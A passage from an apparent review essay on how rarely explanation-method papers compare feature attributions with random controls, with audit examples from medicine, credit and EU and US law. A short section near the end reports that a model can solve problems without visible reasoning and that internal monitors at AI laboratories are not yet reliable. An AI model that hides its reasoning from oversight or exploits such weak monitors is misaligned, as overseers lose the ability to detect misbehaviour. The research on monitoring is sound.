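About 103 papers therefore reported no test that could have included a random ranking. Many of the others didn't either, because a quantitative evaluation doesn't have to measure faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues also list the tests used in a wider set of 361 papers, which includes some that only apply or evaluate existing methods. Of these, 31 ran a deletion or insertion test, while 62 compared explanations with what people expected to see, which measures plausibility. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing deletion curves with a random ranking, but they didn't record which papers had done so. Even if all 31 had, that would be only about 9% of the set.

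Some of the other 91% may not have needed a comparison with random, because the set includes decision rules, typical examples and written explanations, for which a random ranking of features may make no sense. The review would also have missed any control that appeared only in an appendix.

The second, more recent review is *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from six machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. The questions were about what the papers claimed, not whether the claims were sound. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 74% claimed to compare their method with existing ones. The faithfulness figures were similar for two other conferences in 2025: 62% at one on computer vision and 55% at one on language.

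None of the 20 questions was about random controls. About 44% of the papers didn't claim any faithfulness experiment, so they presumably had no random control, but the review has no data on how many of the other 56% had one. Only about 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, and the results aren't broken down by topic. The coding is also uncertain, because Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 96%.

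They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used feature attribution. Only 12 had used quantitative metrics to check whether their explanations were correct, and 8 had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and mostly academic, but it suggests that random controls are uncommon in practice too.

The third review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), is the least useful for this question. Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers with a keyword search of titles and abstracts. They narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts also contained terms such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a study with people.

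Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the true share could be much higher. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of their papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11%. The three samples differ, but the use of a keyword search probably explains much of the gap. A keyword search would work even less well for random controls, because abstracts seldom mention them. A user study also can't replace a random control, since people may find an unfaithful explanation convincing.

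The reviews suggest that roughly a third to a half of papers on explanation methods report no faithfulness test in which a random control could appear. The share of the remaining papers that include one is unknown. Even an exact count of missing controls wouldn't show how many below-random results were missed, because the rate of such results varies widely among studies that did run a control. It ranges from 7 of 41 comparisons on Fidelity+ in Yuan and colleagues' graph survey to nearly every comparison for the three basic methods in ROAR.

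### Results without a control

A below-random result can go unreported simply because nobody compared the method with a random ranking. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes at least one faithfulness metric, one stability metric and one check with randomised weights or labels, but no comparison with a random ranking. In one of their model reports, integrated gradients has an insertion area of 0.74. That would be a good result if random orders averaged 0.5 on the same images and a bad one if they averaged 0.8, but the checklist doesn't require reporting the random average.

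Comparing several methods only with each other doesn't show whether any of them beats random. In the earlier model with four features, random orders had an average deletion area of 5.0. If three methods scored 5.5, 5.75 and 6.0, a paper could correctly report that the first outperformed the other two, although all three were worse than random.

A control can also be too weak to be useful. Suh and colleagues describe user studies in which people chose between the new explanation and a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

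*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every finding against an explicit null model, such as the same network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found "significant" activity in a dead salmon. Like the weight-scrambling tests, a comparison with a random-weight network shows whether an explanation depends on what the network learned, but it can't replace a comparison with a random ranking.

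### Signs and magnitudes

Researchers often drop the signs of attribution scores before ranking features. This can move a method from below random to above it, as squaring the scores did in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. A paper that used only squared scores would correctly report a result above random, but its readers would not learn that the signed scores had done worse than random.

Sometimes a software default determines which version of a method is tested. SmoothGrad's published formula averages the signed gradients, but Hooker and colleagues note that the open-source code squares them first by default. On ROAR, the published version scored worse than random and the squared version scored much better, so two papers could both report results for "SmoothGrad" and reach opposite conclusions.

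Dropping the signs can turn the worst possible correlation into the best. Suppose a method gives three features scores of 3, 1 and −2, and their measured effects are −3, −1 and 2. The rank correlation is −1, because the method has every direction wrong. Without the signs, both lists become 3, 1 and 2, and the correlation is +1. Both numbers are correct, but only the first shows that the method is wrong about whether each feature raises or lowers the output. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers this by requiring authors to state whether their scores are signed.

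### Choosing among settings

A deletion test requires several choices, and *Back to the Baseline* documents that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to at least one of them, the replacement value. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) deliberately exploited this freedom. They tried 18 combinations of three common replacements (two kinds of noise, and blur), three step sizes, and rescaling the scores or not, and searched for the one that most favoured each of three attribution methods.

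The table gives their results for a set of small chest X-ray images. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Settings | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

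Each method comes first in the row chosen to favour it. On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place (25.19) to first (19.31). The search had less effect on 100 ImageNet photographs, where plain gradients stayed first throughout.

Wickstrøm and colleagues didn't include a random ranking, so their results don't show whether the same search could lift a method from below random to above it. Arithmetic suggests that it often could. A method with no information about the model beats a single random ranking half the time, so across three independent settings it wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real settings overlap, which would lower that figure, but reporting only the best setting, or only the most favourable of several metrics, still makes a useless method look better than it is.

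Their remedy is to rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks. This makes it much harder to pick a favourable setting, but it still only compares the methods with each other. Adding a random ranking as another method would show whether any of them beat chance.

### An average that combines opposite results

Most papers report one average over many inputs, which can combine strongly positive and strongly negative correlations. Suppose a bank's model uses nine features to assess 100 loan applicants. For each applicant, an analyst computes the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of changing each feature.

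| Applicants | Number | Rank correlation for each |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | +0.8 |
| Rejected | 30 | −0.7 |
| All | 100 | +0.35 on average |

The average is (70 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.35. The individual correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.69, so the standard error of the average is 0.069. The average is therefore about five standard errors above zero. The analyst can truthfully report that the method is clearly better than random, but the ranking is nearly reversed for the rejected applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

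Chance can't explain those 30 cases. With nine features, a random ranking has a correlation of −0.7 or lower about 2% of the time, so random rankings would produce about two such applicants in 100.

The average also depends on the mix of applicants. With 50 accepted and 50 rejected, it would be +0.05, no better than random. With 30 accepted and 70 rejected, it would be −0.25, below random. The same method on the same model could therefore produce any of the three findings, depending only on who applied.

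Nadaf's average of −0.027 for the reward model ArmoRM is a mild example of this, since it combines a correlation of −0.282 with two slightly positive ones. Nadaf's table lists all three, but a paper with thousands of inputs can't print every value. It can instead report how many are strongly negative and how many would be expected by chance. Jain and Wallace did something similar for attention by reporting the share of texts with a significant correlation.

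Averages over images raise the same concern. One way to check them is to rank the attribution methods separately for each image and measure how well the rankings agree. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains the scale, on which 1 means every image produces the same ranking, a value near 0 means the rankings look random, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* applied this check and two others to common faithfulness metrics and found the metrics unreliable for the model it studied. When rankings differ this much between images, the method with the best average may be a poor choice for many of them.

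### The wording of the ROAR abstract

A paper's abstract can also put a result in a different category than the body does. In the first version of the ROAR abstract, Hooker and colleagues wrote that several methods were "less accurate" than a random assignment of importance. In a later version, they wrote that the methods were less accurate than random or on par with it, and in the final version, that many popular methods were "not better than" random.

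In the body of the final version, Hooker and colleagues still write that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation "consistently perform worse" than random on all three datasets and at every level of removal. Guided backpropagation was actually slightly better than random at the lowest level. Their conclusion describes the same methods as "worse or on par".

The final abstract is literally true, because a method that does worse than random is also not better than random. But someone who reads only the abstract will probably assume that the method and random scored about the same, and won't think to ask why the method consistently scored worse.

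The final abstract is also imprecise in the opposite direction. It says only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared outperform random, but the body reports that simply squaring the basic scores also did, by a small margin. The wording changed between versions, but the versions don't give a reason.

### Papers that report the loss openly

Other papers make results below random easy to find. In their graph survey, Yuan and colleagues mark every cell in the results tables where an explainer did worse than random edge scores. Most of the marked cells concern one metric and a few datasets.

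*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) compared five attribution methods with a random control on a BERT language model. The model classified texts similar to its training data and texts from a different source. Many faithfulness scores were higher on the texts from a different source, but the random control's scores rose as well, so the increase alone doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. In one case, gradient times input had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, DeepLIFT 0.25 and attention 0.22, which would have looked respectable without the random control's score of 0.27.

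One method, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, consistently scored above random on both kinds of text. The paper recommends using an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it scores above a random control on that data, and suggests using the size of the gap to measure the method's faithfulness.

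## Using attribution in audits

Leaving out a random control does the most harm when someone acts on the explanation. Auditors checking a model for a hospital, a bank or a regulator may use attribution to find a feature the model should not use, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, or to show that it uses no such feature. They may also need it to give someone the reasons for a decision, such as a refused loan.

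### How a bad ranking harms each use

When an auditor searches for a forbidden feature, a method that scores below random ranks it near the bottom, so the auditor examines harmless features first. This wastes time, but the auditor can test each lead, and a run of useless leads is a reason to distrust the method.

Someone who receives reasons for a decision usually can't test them. If a bank used the earlier four-feature model and the poor ranking c, d, a, b, an applicant who worked on c and d could gain at most 3 points instead of 7, and might not learn that the ranking was poor until the bank refused them again.

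The worst case is an audit meant to show that a model uses no forbidden feature, because nobody investigates further once the map looks clean. Suppose one model in five uses such a feature, and the auditor looks at the maps and then either raises an alarm or passes the model. The table compares four hypothetical methods.

| Method | Alarm if the feature is used | Alarm if it is not | Chance the feature is used, after an alarm | Chance the feature is used, after a pass |
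|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Weak but above random | 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| No better than random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Below random | 5% | 20% | 6% | 23% |

If the chance of a problem starts at 20%, a pass from the weak method lowers it only to 18%, while a pass from the below-random method raises it to 23%, even though the auditor will take that pass as reassurance. An alarm from the weak method is still somewhat useful.

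Interpretability tools for language models have a similar asymmetry. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that these tools can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

### Finding a feature nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault the user doesn't already suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

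They confirmed that a network relied on the signal with a direct test. They took images without the signal that the network had put in other classes, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the signal's class / images tested

A network counted as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared saliency maps for images containing the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first number in each cell is for a network that relied on the tag, and the second is for one that ignored it.

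| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. For gradients on dog breeds, the network that ignored the tag had the higher similarity, by more than three standard errors, so an auditor comparing the two networks would suspect the wrong one. The maps probably marked the ignored tag because a printed tag has sharp edges, which many saliency maps highlight regardless of what the network has learned.

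Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know about it. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar maps for both, with similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps differed, but two normal networks might differ as much. The test is also harsh, since a real auditor who samples ordinary images would probably come across some with tags. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

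In another experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
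|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad helped a little, since people without a warning rated the faulty classifier 3 rather than 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people should clearly reject a faulty classifier. Only those who had received the warning and used TCAV came close to doing so. TCAV measures how much a concept named by the user affects a class, so someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

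*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious signals. It proposes a score that can compare any two kinds of explanation. Both conclusions could be right, because an explanation can contain information about a fault even if people looking at it don't notice that information.

### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

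Hospitals often judge a heatmap by whether it marks what a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods this way on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the correct outlines, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination. On average, its overlap with the correct outlines was 26.6% worse than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%). The hottest point on its heatmap fell inside the correct outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists. The results varied a lot between findings. Overlap was 76.2% worse than the benchmark for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

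Accurate classification didn't guarantee a good map. The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Low resolution may be one cause. The Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 143 by 143 pixels, too coarse to trace a wire.

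Grad-CAM's score of 35.7% is probably well above chance, so these results don't show that it did worse than random. The chance that a random point lands on a device equals the share of the image the device covers, which is small for tubes and wires.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match between a map and a radiologist's outline has several possible causes. The network may use the wrong part of the image and the map may show this correctly, the network may use the right part and the map may be wrong, or both may be wrong. In the second case, a hospital might reject a sound model. A good match is also ambiguous, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. A map that marked the middle of the chest regardless of what the network used would often match the outline of an enlarged heart.

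Later studies report better matches. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps had a mean overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of lung lesions. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the maps to 99.9% with them. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing each scan a second time.

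*PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians gave 100 chest X-ray heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, but an auditor would also want to see heatmaps from incorrect ones. In 9% of the maps, the clinicians noticed signs that the model was attending to an artefact. Those cases deserve the most attention, and editing the artefact out of the image would show whether the prediction depends on it.

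### Two frames or the whole clip

Comparing a map with a doctor's outline doesn't show how much the model uses the outlined region. Han and Kim (2026) measured this for heart ultrasound in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. Their models take a 32-frame clip and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each clip.

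Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, because a black hole in an ultrasound image would itself be a signal. They made the same kind of replacement in an equally large control region and calculated

dependence = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control region|

They also replaced the parts of the highlighted region outside the ventricle, in case the model relied on something the experts had not outlined. They scored random maps the same way to find the chance level of overlap.

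| Result on adult scans | VideoMAE (a transformer) | R(2+1)D (a convolutional network) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control region | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% |
| How well overlap identified cases that depended on the ventricle (chance is 0.5) | 0.515 | 0.666 |

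The two models differ by a factor of three in how much they depend on the ventricle, even though their maps overlap it to a similar degree. Both models' maps located the ventricle far better than chance. But the amount of overlap in a given case was no better than random at predicting whether the transformer depended on the ventricle in that case, and was only a weak predictor, though above random, for the convolutional network.

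The result also depended on how many frames Han and Kim altered. When they first replaced the ventricle only in the two frames with outlines, the transformer's prediction changed by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control region, so the model appeared not to use the ventricle at all. But the ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames. When they replaced it in all 32, the effect was twice that of the control region.

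The same caution applies to the 62% of cases in which neither region mattered on its own. The model may be able to use either one, so to show that it ignores the ventricle, an auditor would also have to replace both regions together.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Auditors often have no access to a model's internal workings. One workaround is to study an open model and assume that a closed one works similarly. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption with eleven language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They deleted one sentence of a prompt at a time and measured the change in each model's preference for "true" over "false" as the answer to a question about a passage. They compared these changes across pairs of models using r², the square of the ordinary correlation.

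The median r² was 0.718 for the models' answers but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median for deletion effects was 0.404. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median over all pairs to 0.168. The three deletion medians correspond to correlations of about 0.67, 0.64 and 0.41, if the correlations are positive. An audit should report the correlation itself, because a surrogate with every effect reversed would get the same r² as a perfect one.

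For deleted sentences, the median r² of 0.451 is well above the 0.175 from the control, which used shuffled attributions, but far below the best possible result of at least 0.913, which came from repeated measurements of the same model.

Some of the agreement on answers was also to be expected, because two models that usually answer correctly will both prefer "true" for one group of questions and "false" for the other, even if they agree on little else. Among questions whose correct answer was "false", the medians were 0.407 for answers and 0.429 for the effects of deletion.

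Attention patterns agreed closely between open models, with a median r² of 0.904 for average attention, but they barely predicted the effects of deleting sentences (median r² of 0.002). An auditor who relied on the agreement between models would mistakenly judge the surrogate to be excellent.

Accuracy also varies widely between prompts, which the median doesn't show. The best open surrogate for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and counting shared words gave 63%. On the other two thirds of prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. An auditor could therefore rely on the surrogate's explanations only when one sentence strongly supports its answer.

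These checks need the closed model's word probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get any word probabilities from either one.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

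The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses in the first group and medical devices among the products in the second. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, so the new dates don't by themselves determine when people can use it.

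In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already requires lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

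The commentary doesn't require any one method for choosing the reasons. It accepts two for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. A lender can report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
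|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Credit history | 32 | 45 | 40 |

The applicant is 20 points short on income and 13 on credit history by the first method, but only 5 short on income and 8 on credit history by the second, so the main reason changes from income to credit history. For a scorecard, SHAP computes these same differences, apart from the sign, when its baseline is the same group. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender who uses one needs an attribution method to find the reasons.

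Neither the AI Act nor Regulation B requires a faithfulness test or a comparison with random attributions. A lender whose method ranks factors in reverse would still violate Regulation B by giving inaccurate reasons, but it could do so for years without knowing because the regulation doesn't specify how to check them.

The EU amendment may make some direct tests easier. Checking whether a model treats people differently by ethnicity, for example, can require data on ethnicity, which European law protects. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems had an exceptional permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may rely on it only where strictly necessary.

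### Monitors at AI laboratories

AI laboratories audit their models for misbehaviour, but reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to do this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

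Some of these monitors already run in production, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic can start an investigation when such a monitor raises an alarm, but it shouldn't clear a model just because the monitor raised none.

Lindsey also describes investigations of past incidents, in which investigators often need to find out what in the context drove a model's decision. This is an attribution question, and they can often test the answer by changing the suspected part and running the model again.

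### Checks worth running

An audit should start by stating exactly what the attribution is supposed to explain. Nguyen gives the example of a language model that invents a fact while summarising a document. An attribution over everything the model has read may give most of the credit to the words the model has just written. Those words may themselves depend on the document, so this result doesn't show that the document didn't matter. In one experiment, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. To ask which part of the document led to the invented fact, an auditor should keep the model's earlier words fixed and score only the document. The faithfulness test should then alter only the document and measure the probability of the original output, without generating a new one.

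The audit question also determines how much to alter the input. Testing a claim about a whole ultrasound clip requires altering the whole clip. To check whether slightly more income would help an applicant, an auditor needs to make a small change in income, because the impossibility theorem shows that SHAP and similar scores can't reliably answer that question.

Random controls require little more than extra runs of the model. If an auditor runs the same test on a method and 19 random rankings, an uninformative method has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. With 199 random rankings, each chance falls to 0.5%. The auditor should remove regions of the same size and shape for the random rankings as for the method. Content-blind controls, such as an edge filter, a central box or a count of shared words, show how much of the method's success comes from the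 input alone.

Auditors should report a result for each case, because an average can hide reversed rankings for one group, as in the earlier bank example. Suppose the method does worse than 95% of random rankings on 40 of 200 loan decisions, when chance would produce about 10. If most of those 40 are refusals, the bank should not use the method to explain refusals.

The auditor should also repeat the test with several replacement values, including at least one that keeps the input realistic, and report all the results. If a method beats random when blur replaces the removed pixels but scores worse than random when noise replaces them, reporting only one of those results would be misleading.

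When the auditor already suspects a feature, a direct test is better than any attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score is a good model for this test. An auditor who pastes a hospital tag onto X-rays should also try a meaningless patch of the same size, because pasting anything onto an X-ray may change the prediction. If the tag switches 30% of the predictions and the meaningless patch switches 28%, the tag itself has little effect.

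A direct test can also support a limited claim that a model does not use a feature. If adding the tag to 300 randomly chosen images switches none of the predictions, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would switch fewer than 1% of predictions on similar images. Saliency maps cannot provide such a bound. But the bound covers only the feature tested. A lender that changes each applicant's recorded sex and sees no effect has not shown that the model ignores sex, because the model may infer it from other information.

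Companies can also deliberately manipulate explanations, so auditors should compute their own where they can.

### Attribution as a source of leads

A direct test works only for a feature someone has thought of, so attribution is most useful for suggesting features nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues found it weakest at this task, but it can still be worth using because a list of leads doesn't need to be very accurate.

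Suppose a model has 500 input features, one of which is forbidden, and the auditor can directly test only 25 of them. Choosing the 25 at random would include the forbidden feature 5% of the time. An attribution method that ranks it in the top 25 in 30% of audits would include it six times as often, and the direct tests would catch the method's false alarms. But finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model is clean, because the method would still miss the feature in 70% of audits.

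This argument assumes that the method does better than random for the kind of feature in question. If it puts the forbidden feature in the top 25 only 1% of the time, the auditor would do better choosing features at random. The auditor can check this beforehand with a planted feature, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. It also makes sense to reserve some of the 25 tests for features that people who know the data suspect. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a radiographer might have thought to check without an attribution map.
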